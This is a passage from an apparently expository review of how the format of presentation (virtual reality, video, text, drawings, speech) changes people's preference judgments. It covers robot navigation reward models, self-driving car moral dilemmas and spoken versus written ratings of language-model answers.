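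Each answer was either A or B, so at least two of a person's three answers to a pair always matched. Given the agreement figures, all three must have matched on (69.2 + 68.6 + 67.0 − 100) / 2 = 52.4% of pairs. On the rest, the answer from one interface differed from the other two: virtual reality on 14.6% of pairs, overhead video on 16.2% and first-person video on 16.8%. Virtual reality should have differed most often if immersion had a strong effect of its own, and overhead video if viewpoint did. The split is nearly even, as it would be if people simply answered inconsistently. But each interface could still have shifted preferences in its own way and to a similar extent, which would also give an even split.

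The differences between participants are weaker evidence than they look, because chance could explain some of them. de Heuvel and colleagues found considerable variation in how well people's answers agreed across interfaces, and took it as a further reason to keep the interface constant. With only 25 pairs each, people who all had a true agreement rate of 69% would still show a spread of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 25), or about 9 points, which is close to the 9.6 observed between virtual reality and overhead video. The spread between the two videos was 14.2 points, more than chance would explain, so people probably did differ there. Some may have been more sensitive to viewpoint than others, or just less consistent.

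### Which routes won when the answers differed

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that the interface has an effect. When a person chose different routes from the same pair in two interfaces, de Heuvel and colleagues compared the two routes' length, duration, speed, curvature, closest distance to the person, and area under the path, which measures how far a route strays from the direct line. When people changed their answer between virtual reality and a video, the route they chose in the video tended to be shorter and straighter, and it sometimes passed nearer to the person. The routes chosen from above were also straighter than those chosen in first-person video.

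Wavering alone should not produce this pattern, because switches towards longer and shorter routes would roughly cancel out. The routes people chose in virtual reality therefore suggest they tolerated a detour if it kept the robot further away.

de Heuvel and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences, because they had not controlled how the two routes in a pair differed. That is a good reason not to say which feature mattered. Straight routes are usually also short, and they may pass closer to the person, so a preference for any one of these would show up in the others. It does not prevent a test of whether the average difference is zero. Each participant had about eight disagreements for any two interfaces, which would give 31 personal averages to test. With six features and three pairs of interfaces there are 18 averages in all, and a few of them would probably look lopsided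 by chance.

### Three sets of labels, three trained robots

The researchers next divided the answers by interface and trained a reward model on each set of 775 choices. Each model was a small neural network that scored the robot's behaviour at every step. They then trained one navigation policy per interface for 500,000 steps on a weighted sum:

reward = 0.2 × preference score + 0.8 × task reward

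The task reward paid the robot for reaching its goal and penalised delay, collisions, loops and jerky movement. A baseline policy trained on the task reward alone. de Heuvel and colleagues ran each policy on 1,000 randomly generated scenes:

| Average over 1,000 routes | Virtual reality | Overhead video | First-person video | Baseline without preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
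| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |
| Area under the path | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Routes ending in a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The policy trained on virtual-reality labels left the most room around the person, while the one trained on overhead labels took the most direct routes and passed closest. Both results match the direction of people's choices in those views. The robot trained on overhead labels came 5 cm nearer to the person than the baseline, which used no preference labels, so a developer who used overhead labels to make a robot more considerate would have slightly reduced its clearance.

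People leaned towards shorter and straighter routes in first-person video than in virtual reality, yet the policy trained on their first-person-video answers took the longest and most winding routes of the four. de Heuvel and colleagues call it overly conservative. This may have had little to do with people's preferences. The preference score counts towards the robot's reward at every step, so if the reward model's scores happen to be a little above zero, the robot gets more reward for taking longer. Comparisons between routes may do little to determine the overall level of those scores.

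de Heuvel and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each policy, and they report a single set of results for each. This matters because reinforcement learning can turn the same data into noticeably different policies when the random starting values change. Averaging over 1,000 routes gives a precise description of how one trained network drives. It gives no information about how a second network, trained on the same labels, would drive. A gap of 13 cm between the virtual-reality and overhead policies could reflect the labels or the luck of one training run. The collision rates can't be told apart in any case, since differences of up to a point are within the sampling error of 1,000 routes.

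A researcher could run a stricter test on the existing answers by randomly shuffling each person's three answers to a pair among the interfaces, training three policies on the shuffled sets, and repeating this many times. If the shuffled policies differed from one another as much as the real ones do, the interface would not be needed to explain the differences. Until someone does this, the policies illustrate how an effect of format on people's answers could change a robot's behaviour, but the evidence that it did so here is weak.

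### Feeling sure in virtual reality

Participants felt more confident in their judgments in virtual reality than with either video. They also found it more natural and more fun, and thought it gave a clearer sense of space than first-person video. About 81% ranked it the most useful interface for rating the robot, and nobody ranked first-person video as the interface they would most want to use.

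Confidence would be a reason to trust these labels if it went with accuracy, but a preference has no correct answer to check against. One substitute for accuracy is repeatability. Virtual-reality answers were the odd one out slightly less often than the others, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Another is whether a reward model trained on virtual-reality answers predicts new answers better, but de Heuvel and colleagues report no such figures. Enjoyment of virtual reality could also have raised the confidence ratings by itself. People can also feel strongly about inconsistent choices, as the students who bet in 1971 did when they felt just as strongly about the choices that their own prices contradicted.

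The most relevant standard for a robot that will share a corridor with people is how people react to a real robot. Virtual reality resembles that situation more closely than video does, but researchers have to measure whether it leads people to the same judgments.

### The pedestrian nearest the robot

*Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory at the University of Bonn, separated viewpoint from immersion. The 24 participants watched every scene in virtual reality. Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot drove between them. Participants saw the same robot routes from above, through the eyes of the pedestrian the robot passed at 0.95 m, and through the eyes of one it passed at 2.53 m. After each scene they rated the robot on two seven-point scales, for sociability (warm, likeable) and disturbance (scary, creepy).

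Participants rated the robot as more disturbing from the position of the near pedestrian, whom it almost brushed past, than from above, with averages of about 2.7 and 2.3. From the far pedestrian's position, it was no more disturbing than from above. Participants rated it as less sociable from the near position than from the far one, but the overhead ratings did not differ significantly from either. A first-person view therefore made little difference unless the robot came close, and the overhead view understated the near pedestrian's discomfort.

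Lower ratings need not change which of two routes people choose if both fall by the same amount. Agrawal and colleagues compared a route from a conventional planner with one from a learned policy, which changed lanes earlier. The learned route had the higher average sociability rating from every viewpoint, by 0.09 points from above, 0.04 from far away and 0.35 from a nearby pedestrian's position. Only the last gap was tested, and it was statistically significant. With a gap of only 0.09 points, an annotator watching from above would have had little reason to prefer either route.

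The loss of information was clearer when the robot made a gesture. In a third version, it took the learned route, slowed down and nodded its head at the participant. The nod raised average sociability by 0.98 points for the near pedestrian and 0.71 for the far one, but from above the average was 3.99 with or without it. An overhead viewer can hardly see the nod or feel addressed by it. A developer who collected labels only from overhead views would therefore find no reason to teach the robot to nod, although the people around it would have liked it better.

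### Distance from real and virtual robots

Researchers who compare real robots with virtual ones often measure how close people let the robot come, or how close they go themselves. This is a natural measure for navigation, but it transfers poorly between virtual reality and the real world. *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (Li, van Almkerk and colleagues, 2019) found that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one, and were more uncomfortable with the virtual one. In a related project, *Human-Robot Proxemics*, people kept similar distances in both settings, with an average minimum of 0.4 m. The robot in that project never moved, which may be why they went so near.

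Some of the difference comes from the equipment. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, had a robot guide 30 people around a small art gallery, ten in a real room, ten in virtual reality and ten at a screen with a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, people followed the robot at an average distance of 0.74 m in the real room, 0.98 m in virtual reality and 1.98 m at the screen. Two people in the screen group said they stood back to fit both the robot and the painting into the picture, and those who had never used a gamepad kept the greatest distance. By the fifth painting the three groups no longer differed significantly, but with only ten people in each group, the data were still consistent with a gap of about half a metre between the screen and the real room.

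An average can also hide large differences within individuals. Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, asked the same students to stop an approaching robot at the most comfortable distance, once with a physical robot and once with a virtual copy that a tablet displayed in the real room. For some people the two average distances were identical, and for others they were almost a metre apart. A statistical correction based on the virtual distances cut the error in estimates for the physical robot by 58 to 88%, but the researchers tested it on people with large gaps, who had the most to gain from any correction. Participants also pressed a button to stop the virtual robot but said "stop" to the physical one, so the way of answering changed along with the robot.

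Of the Bonn policies, the one trained on virtual-reality labels kept the robot farthest from the person. If people are warier of virtual robots than of real ones, as Li and colleagues found, part of that extra distance may be a response to the headset rather than a sign of more considerate behaviour. A developer could still use virtual reality to learn that people want more space around a fast robot than a slow one, but should be careful about taking an exact distance from it.

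### Ratings of the same robot, live and on screen

General opinions of a robot seem to depend less on the medium. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) is one of the best-controlled comparisons. An actor and a child-sized humanoid called Roboy performed a conversation of about four and a half minutes, which the researchers also filmed from a spectator's position. Each of the 119 people in the analysis saw it live, in a virtual reality headset, as a 3D video or as an ordinary video. The scene felt most immediate live (4.9 out of 7) and least immediate in ordinary video (3.4), while virtual reality scored 4.5. But the medium had no significant effect on how eerie or likeable people found Roboy, or on whether they would buy one.

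Even the effects that did appear did not change steadily with immersion. Roboy seemed less humanlike in virtual reality (2.9) than live (3.5), with ordinary video in between (3.1). The experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so small differences in likeability may have gone unnoticed.

The same limitation applies more strongly to most of the other reassuring results. Plomin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the real, virtual and screen versions of their guide. If the true difference had been as large as the one they observed, their test would have had about a 16% chance of detecting it. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, had 29 people assemble blocks alongside a robot arm, either in a laboratory or in a browser, and found no significant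 difference in perceived safety or workload. They acknowledge that this does not prove equality. To show that two settings are equivalent, researchers must decide what size of difference is too small to matter, and nobody had a good basis for setting that threshold.

### What people do when the robot is there

Asking people how they would act around a robot gives mixed results, because they may respond to the same feature of the robot on video and in person but still misjudge what they would do. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, filmed a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door for it. They shot the videos from a passer-by's viewpoint and showed them to 385 people online. In one version the robot stopped and waited. In another it turned its head to the person, asked for help aloud and looked back at the door. The researchers then staged both versions at the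 same door with 26 people, 13 for each.

| | Robot waits silently | Robot looks and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived social intelligence, video (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Perceived social intelligence, live (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| "I would have responded like the person in the video" (out of 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| People who opened the door, live | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

The gap in social intelligence ratings between the two versions was similar on video (0.68 points) and live (0.52). The videos also correctly predicted which version would get more help, but they poorly predicted how many people would help a silent robot. Online viewers leaned towards agreeing that they would have opened the door, as the person in the film did, but only one person in 13 did so at the real door. Seeing someone help may have shown the viewers what the robot needed, whereas the people at the door had to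 work it out. The live group was also much younger, averaging 21 years old compared with 39 for the online viewers.

Hauser and colleagues chose these two versions for the live test because the video results suggested that a small sample would be enough to tell them apart. This makes it an easy test of whether video results hold up live, since preference labels often have to capture much finer distinctions, such as between a robot that only speaks and one that only gestures. Video ratings of social intelligence for those two robots were so close that the researchers estimated they would need 6,902 people to detect the difference live.

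Groups can get similar overall results while behaving differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to protect computer servers in two campus buildings, helped by patrolling robots that warned them of intruders. Half walked through the real buildings, and the other half used an on-screen replica, where each person's character moved at that person's measured walking speed. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, awareness of the situation or performance.

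But the two groups did the job differently. In the real buildings, people mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, since every trip took effort, while people in the replica patrolled. By the last round, participants in the real buildings reported more physical demand, and those in the replica reported more mental demand. The groups also described the robots differently. One person in the real buildings called them "glorified security cameras", while one in the replica described the robot as an assistant. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each came from, which could have exaggerated the contrast. If the contrast is real, people in the real buildings would want a good camera feed from the robots because they watch from the monitoring room, and people in the replica would want early warnings because they patrol.

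Even within virtual reality, a coarse measure can miss a change in how people treat a robot. In *Feel the Presence*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2026) compared 12 people wearing gloves that let them feel virtual objects with 24 people from an earlier experiment who had held ordinary controllers. Both groups helped a stranded robot about 96 to 97% of the time, which left almost no room for a difference. But several people with gloves tapped the robot or used their feet on it, and one gave it a high-five, while only one person with controllers tapped it. People with gloves also felt differently about the robot. Because the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, some of these differences may have been there from the start.

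Most of these researchers measured reactions to one robot at a time, using a rating, a distance or an act of help. Preference training relies on comparisons, and none of the researchers had people choose between the same two routes in a headset and then beside a real robot, with some pairs repeated in each setting. That experiment would show whether people would still want the longer, wider routes they favoured in virtual reality when sharing a corridor with a real robot.

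## Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, shown and asked about in different ways

Researchers use hypothetical cases to study what people want a self-driving car to do in a fatal crash, because they cannot stage a real one. Most of these cases are based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers have presented the cases as text, drawings, animations and virtual reality. They have asked some participants what a car should do, and others what they would do themselves or which car they would buy.

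### Choosing between victims in text and in rendered scenes

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tried to separate features of the display that earlier researchers had varied together. Participants travelled in a car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes and, in the first of two studies, also dogs, goats and boars. The rendered version showed the road from the driver's seat, while the text version replaced the scene with words and simple markers on a grey background.

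The first study had 85 participants, who each made 20 choices in both versions. Forty-three of the participants wore a headset and had about four seconds per choice, while the other 42 used a desktop screen with no time limit. In the second study, all 93 participants wore headsets, and the time limit was either about four seconds or much shorter (1.2 seconds for rendered scenes and 1.6 for text).

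In every condition, people spared children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. Their evidence is better for rendered scenes than for headsets. Everyone saw both text and rendered scenes, but in the first study the headset came with a time limit and the desktop did not, so the effects of the headset and the time limit could have cancelled out. The results also don't rule out a large headset effect. In a model related to Bradley-Terry, old age lowered a victim's score by 7.4 on average, and the headset raised an elderly victim's score by an estimated 2.0, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.0.

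Small effects are also harder to see when choices are this lopsided. If a display reduced the gap between scores by half a point, a 90% preference would fall to about 85%, while an even split would become 38 to 62.

Two differences did appear. In the second study, using rendered scenes instead of text raised an elderly victim's score by 4.6 (interval 3.0 to 6.3). The first study's result was in the same direction but less clear. Some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the rendered scenes, so they may have thought they were choosing between two people of similar age. Alternatively, reading the word "elderly" may have made age seem more important than seeing an elderly person did. Children kept their full advantage in the rendered scenes, which suggests that the display did not make people care less about age in general.

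The very short time limit instead weakened all the preferences by a similar proportion. The advantage of being young fell by 3.0 from an average of 8.1, the disadvantage of being old by 2.5 from 6.9, and the advantage of being female by 1.0 from 2.6, which are drops of 36 to 39%. The estimates are rough, so the close match is partly luck. But random mistakes would produce this pattern, because someone who presses the wrong button or misreads a figure's age gives a noisier answer without valuing anyone differently. A four-second limit seems to have been long enough, since people with unlimited time gave at least 72% of their answers within four seconds.

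### Pushing, pulling and pressing in virtual reality

Other researchers have found much larger differences between text and virtual reality. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which saving five people requires pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. One group read the story and said whether pushing him was morally acceptable and whether they would do it. Another group stood on the bridge in virtual reality and could push him with a joystick. Both groups had ten seconds to respond.

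In the first study, with 20 people in each group, 20% of the readers called the push acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of the headset group pushed. In the second study, with 30 people in each group, 10% of the readers answered yes to each question and 63% of the headset group pushed. Psychologists call the choice that saves more people utilitarian, and by that measure people were far more utilitarian in virtual reality.

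Chance can't explain gaps of 53 and 60 points, even in groups this small, but the headset group's experience differed in more than the display. They had first practised pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone. On the bridge, a voice suggested pushing the man and urged them to do it now if they were going to, although it added that the choice was theirs. In the second study, the headset group also scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, though these scores did not predict who pushed. Francis and colleagues tested whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing by giving text dilemmas to 40 more people, half of whom answered with a joystick. They found no significant difference between the two halves, but they did not test the effect of the practice or the voice.

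The gap appeared again in a later experiment, described in the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025). Participants drank alcohol or a placebo before facing the footbridge problem. With either drink, they were more willing to push the person off the bridge in virtual reality than in text.

When people only have to pull a lever, the difference is much smaller. In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) gave 30 people five versions of the original trolley problem, both on paper and in virtual reality, and varied which format came first. The person on the side track was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. Participants chose to pull the lever 76.7% of the time on paper and 82% in virtual reality.

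The published test statistic implies that 12 of the 150 answers changed between paper and virtual reality, ten towards pulling the lever and two away from it. People therefore gave the same answer in both formats 92% of the time, more often than people repeated their own judgments of language-model answers or robot videos in a single format. The lever cases were probably easier to answer consistently, since a person could follow one rule throughout, such as always saving the five. Noise alone would produce a split at least as uneven as ten to two about 4% of the time, but that figure treats each person's five answers as independent, so the evidence for an effect of virtual reality is weaker than the figure suggests.

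Niforatos and colleagues gave another 30 people a scenario in which they interrogated a captured bomber. Physical torture, alone or mixed with other methods, made up 2.9% of choices on paper and 16.3% in virtual reality. But the two formats posed quite different problems, because people picked a course of action from a list on paper, while in virtual reality they could try one method after another on a prisoner who refused to talk.

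When a scene lasts several seconds, the result can also depend on which moment the researcher counts as the decision. Pan and Slater (2011), in *Confronting a Moral Dilemma in Virtual Reality*, trained people to operate a lift in a virtual art gallery. A visitor on the lift began shooting at five people upstairs. Sending the lift down would save them but endanger one person on the ground floor. In an online survey, 84% of those given this case first said they would send the lift down. Of 18 people in the simulation, only 39% did so with their first button press, but 78% had done so by the end. They had just practised pressing the other button to take visitors up, so many first presses were probably habit or panic. People would seem less utilitarian in virtual reality than in the survey if the researcher counted first presses, but final positions show no clear difference.

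| Action that saves more people | Would do it, in text | Did it, in simulation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a bridge (first study) | 10% | 70% | Groups of 20 and 20 |
| Push a man off a bridge (second study) | 10% | 63% | Groups of 30 and 30 |
| Pull a lever | 77% | 82% | The same 30 people |
| Send the gunman's lift down (final position) | 84% | 78% | Groups of 38 and 18 |

Afterwards, Pan and Slater also gave the footbridge problem in writing to all 36 participants, including 18 who had faced a version with the numbers reversed. Six of the 18 who had been in an immersive room, with the scene projected around them, said they would push the man, compared with none of the 18 who had used a desktop screen. If that difference holds in larger samples, an immersive scene can alter the text answers that follow it, and experiments that show every format to the same people would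 have to allow for this.

### Why the results conflict

The kind of dilemma explains much of the pattern. In the footbridge problem, saving more lives means breaking a rule against killing someone with your own hands, and most readers follow the rule. In one large survey that Pan and Slater cite, only 12% would push the man, while 85% would divert the trolley. A display could therefore increase pushing by much more than it could increase diverting. In the experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues, drivers had to hit one of two victims, and a rule against killing did not favour either. Their answers depended on how they weighed a child's life against an adult's, and seeing the victims rendered gave them little reason to change that.

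People may also act differently from how they judge. Readers of the footbridge story gave nearly the same answer whether they were asked what was acceptable or what they would do, so asking about action was not enough to change the result. Sütfeld and colleagues had participants choose a lane themselves in every condition, so their comparison of text with rendered scenes does not test the difference between judging and acting, which may explain the footbridge gap.

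Time pressure is a less likely cause. The readers and the headset group in the footbridge experiments both had ten seconds to respond, and the drivers' choices shifted only when they had less than two seconds.

None of these experiments on moral dilemmas varied viewpoint separately, though it differs across the scenarios. The driver sits in the vehicle that will kill someone, the person on the footbridge stands beside a potential victim, and many surveys show the scene from above. In virtual reality, changing only the viewpoint altered how disturbing people found a robot.

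Francis and colleagues suggest that virtual reality affects people's choices by making the deaths vivid. They draw on the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach value both to actions, such as pushing, and to outcomes, such as five deaths. On this account, when people read the dilemma, their aversion to pushing a man is strong enough to decide their answer. In the headset, they see the five people on the track and hear them shout for help, so the outcome of doing nothing counts for more.

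Maćkiewicz, Wodowski and Andrusiewicz (2023), in *Why do people seem to be more utilitarian in VR*, tested this explanation with two virtual-reality experiments. They found that the utilitarian tendency was robust but the vividness of the harm did not adequately explain it. They also argue that Cushman's theory does not predict the effect. One difficulty with the explanation is that a headset makes both the push and the five deaths more vivid, and vividness alone does not determine which should matter more. In the footbridge scene, for example, the man also shouts if the participant pushes him.

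Emotion does not clearly explain people's choices either. Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the virtual footbridge scene, but the size of the rise did not predict who pushed. Some researchers have linked physical arousal to utilitarian choices, and others have linked it to refusals. In *You can't judge me!* (Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues, 2024), 62 people read text dilemmas inside a headset. Higher arousal was associated with more utilitarian answers only when the dilemma involved harming someone directly. Being watched by a realistic virtual character made no difference, although an earlier experiment had found that human observers make people less utilitarian.

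Domurat, a psychologist at the University of Silesia, proposes using immersion when viewpoint, emotion or social context is part of the decision, and a standard task otherwise. Deciding whether to push a man off a bridge involves a good deal of these factors, while choosing between a child and an adult in the road seems to involve little of them.

### Drawings and animations for an observer

Designers of self-driving cars may want to know what people think a car should consider, as well as which victim they would spare. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked university students to rate the relevance of considerations including injury, age, legality and damage to the car from 1 to 5. The students judged what the car should do from an observer's perspective. One group of 103 saw black-and-white drawings, and another of 101 saw 3D animations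 of the same scenes. Each scene had a low-risk version and a dangerous version in which the brakes had failed.

The animations changed the order of priorities in a low-risk scene about damage to the car. With drawings, students rated protecting the car at 3.81 and physical harm at 2.66. With animations, physical harm came first at 3.38, and protecting the car fell to 3.11. Most other differences were smaller. Across all dangerous scenes, physical harm averaged 4.63 with animations and 4.54 with drawings.

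Gros and colleagues read the results as a utilitarian shift, with more weight on preventing harm and less on property, but some of the ratings fit this poorly. In dangerous scenes, animations also raised the rated relevance of the victims' social status from 1.56 to 1.81. The average rating for protecting the car in those scenes was slightly higher with animations, but not significantly.

The two groups took part about a year apart, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. Animation also added colour, movement and depth at once. When Gros and colleagues asked whether each scene was dangerous, students correctly identified low-risk scenes 60% of the time with drawings but only 50% with animations. People who think the car might hit a pedestrian have good reason to care less about its paintwork. The animation may therefore have changed what they thought was happening without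 changing their values.

### A street without traffic lights

The same thing can happen with everyday traffic. Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018), in *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, asked 42 students in Montréal and Toronto to choose between two versions of a street crossing, one with traffic lights and human drivers, and one with no lights and self-driving cars that gave way to pedestrians. The students chose first after reading a description, again after watching an animation, and a third time after putting on a headset and walking across the virtual street.

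Half the participants preferred the self-driving cars after reading, under 40% after the animation, and 70% after the headset. Among women, about 70% favoured the existing street after reading and after the animation, but about 70% favoured the self-driving cars after the headset. Because the same people answered each time, at least 30% of all participants must have changed their answer between the animation and the headset. Noise is unlikely to have caused such a one-sided shift, so something in the experiment must have changed their preferences.

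Immersion may not have caused the change. Participants always gave their three answers in the same order, and the headset stage included ten trials in which the self-driving cars stopped whenever a participant stepped into the road. By the last answer, participants had learned from what felt like experience that the cars were safe. Whether that answer was the best informed of the three depends on whether real cars would stop as reliably as the simulated ones.

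Farooq and colleagues also report that preferences became more consistent in virtual reality, but nobody answered twice in the same format. They base this on a statistical model using traits such as age and gender, which fitted the headset answers better. They measured fit against a coin toss, which a model without information about the participants can beat when answers split 70–30 but not when they split evenly. Only the headset model also included whether people had used a headset before.

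### Forcing a choice of victim

The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. Visitors saw simple overhead drawings of a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash, and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups could differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features, and the researchers estimated from the choices how much each feature counted. Visitors had no way to say that a feature should not count at all. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women and fit people were weaker.

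In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey about how to program self-driving cars. One version offered two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added a third option, to treat both groups' lives equally.

When participants had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was a third option. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to all eight questions except the one about whether to save more people or fewer. In another study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred to allow on the road a car whose decisions depended only on factors such as the number of people at risk, rather than one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status.

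A forced choice shows whom people lean towards saving, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference. If 87.7% choose to save a woman over a man, the Bradley-Terry formula puts her score almost 2 above his. A car that picked the higher-scoring outcome would then save the woman every time, although at most 2.1% of the people given a third option asked for that policy.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defended the Moral Machine in *Reply to*. They objected that the survey's first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, though it could equally well have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also argued that anyone who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it when judging the Moral Machine's crashes, because the groups always differed in something else too. If millions had done so, they argued, age would have had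 no weight in the results.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a less attractive wording with 843 Americans, saying that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%. But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, support for the impartial option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording may not explain all of that drop, because the participants came from a different online panel and none were British. The majority view on lawfulness changed, with 53.1% now wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

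Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who judged 13 crashes and then set a slider for each feature, with the middle meaning that the feature should not matter. On the sliders, most users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, where the forced choices had shown only weak preferences, the middle was the most common setting. The sliders clearly conflicted with the choices only on social status, where users had chosen to save high-status people but set the slider to the middle.

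The sliders would tend to keep the two sets of answers alike, because each one started at a position that the software had estimated from the user's own choices. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but for some features, most users left the slider where it was. The users had also volunteered to explain their decisions, and may have wanted to defend them.

Results differ most between methods on age, and they depend on how the impartial option is defined. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77% wanted the car to treat young and old equally, and in the second, 61% wanted it to ignore age. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) note that "equally" doesn't specify who dies. They replaced it with three specific rules: the car stays on course, chooses at random, or alternates between the two kinds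 of victim. Only 41% of answers from their 102 participants favoured impartiality between a child and an elderly person, compared with 74% between a doctor and a homeless person and 90% between a man and a woman.

Support for impartiality also depended on the rule the car would follow. Across the three dilemmas, people chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. Every participant saw all nine combinations, so differences between groups of people cannot explain this. A survey that offers only "treat equally" may therefore find more agreement than would remain once a programmer had to choose a specific rule.

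### Reversals and answers to different questions

Comparing the questions resolves some of these conflicts. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to buy one. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, nearly 2,000 participants in this research thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather own one that put its occupants first.

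The first answer is about a rule for all cars, and the second is about a purchase, which changes the risk to the buyer's own family but not how other cars behave. A person can want everyone to follow the impartial rule and still not want to be the only one who does. Neither answer is a mistake, but a developer who trained a car on the second would get one that favours its own passengers more than if they had used the first.

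Bigman and Gray's main result is not a preference reversal either. Someone who ranks treating people equally first, saving the woman second and saving the man third will give the majority answer both when there are two options and when there are three. A reversal would require people to favour women when there are two options and men when there are three. The different wordings of the impartial option are closer to the framing effect in the disease problem, because "treat equally" and "ignore personal features" describe nearly the same policy. The three rules that Paulo and colleagues offered are different policies, because staying on course may kill someone who would have survived under a random choice.

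In the footbridge experiments, whether a push is acceptable is also a separate question from whether to push. "Would you do it?" is much closer to the choice in the headset, and most readers answered that they would not push, while most people in the headset did. But the readers were predicting their own behaviour, and people can predict badly without any change in their values, as with the silent robot that needed a door opened.

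The lever experiment has the most closely matched questions, because the same people faced the same five cases on paper and in virtual reality and chose between the same two actions. A few people reversed their answers, but the majority did not switch to the opposite choice in any of the cases. It came closest to switching when a child was on the side track, where 40% pulled the lever on paper and 50% did in virtual reality.

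The group's order of preference reversed between drawings and animations of a low-risk scene, and between an animated street and one that people walked across. Although the questions stayed the same, people's beliefs about the danger probably changed. Researchers can check for this by asking participants what they expect to happen as well as what they prefer, as Gros and colleagues did when they asked whether each scene was dangerous.

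## Language-model answers read on a screen and heard as speech

When a text-to-speech program reads an answer aloud, the words stay the same, but the listener hears them in order at the speaker's pace. A reader can skim, reread a sentence and see at a glance how long the answer is. Many developers of speech models nevertheless convert text datasets into audio and assume that people would prefer to hear the same answers they preferred to read.

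### One hundred pairs of answers in two media

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested that assumption with 100 prompts and two answers to each. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, and a speech program read the answers aloud in a neutral female voice. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people in the United States to read or to listen, and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. Each person judged 20 prompts, so each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

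Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text and received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and then picked the better answer or called a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end at least once.

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues treated the answer with the higher average rating as each group's winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

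Listeners rated answers about seven points higher than readers did, but a shift that applies to every answer doesn't affect which one wins. The researchers found no average shift in the gap between the first and second answer of a pair, which is unsurprising if the answers were numbered arbitrarily. The effect on the gap varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the medium moved the gap by more than 13 points on about a third of the prompts.

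Readers and listeners differed most over two answers to a request for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts with some detail, and the other gave a single fact. Readers preferred the three facts, with an average rating of 82 against 48, and one reader praised the answer for giving "interesting facts about fishes as requested". Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one listener complained that the user had asked for only one fact. This was the most extreme of 100 cases, so chance probably exaggerated the difference.

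### How often two groups of readers would have agreed

Nine people per prompt is a small group, so two groups of nine readers would also disagree about some of the winners. The figure of 53 is hard to interpret without knowing how many such disagreements to expect.

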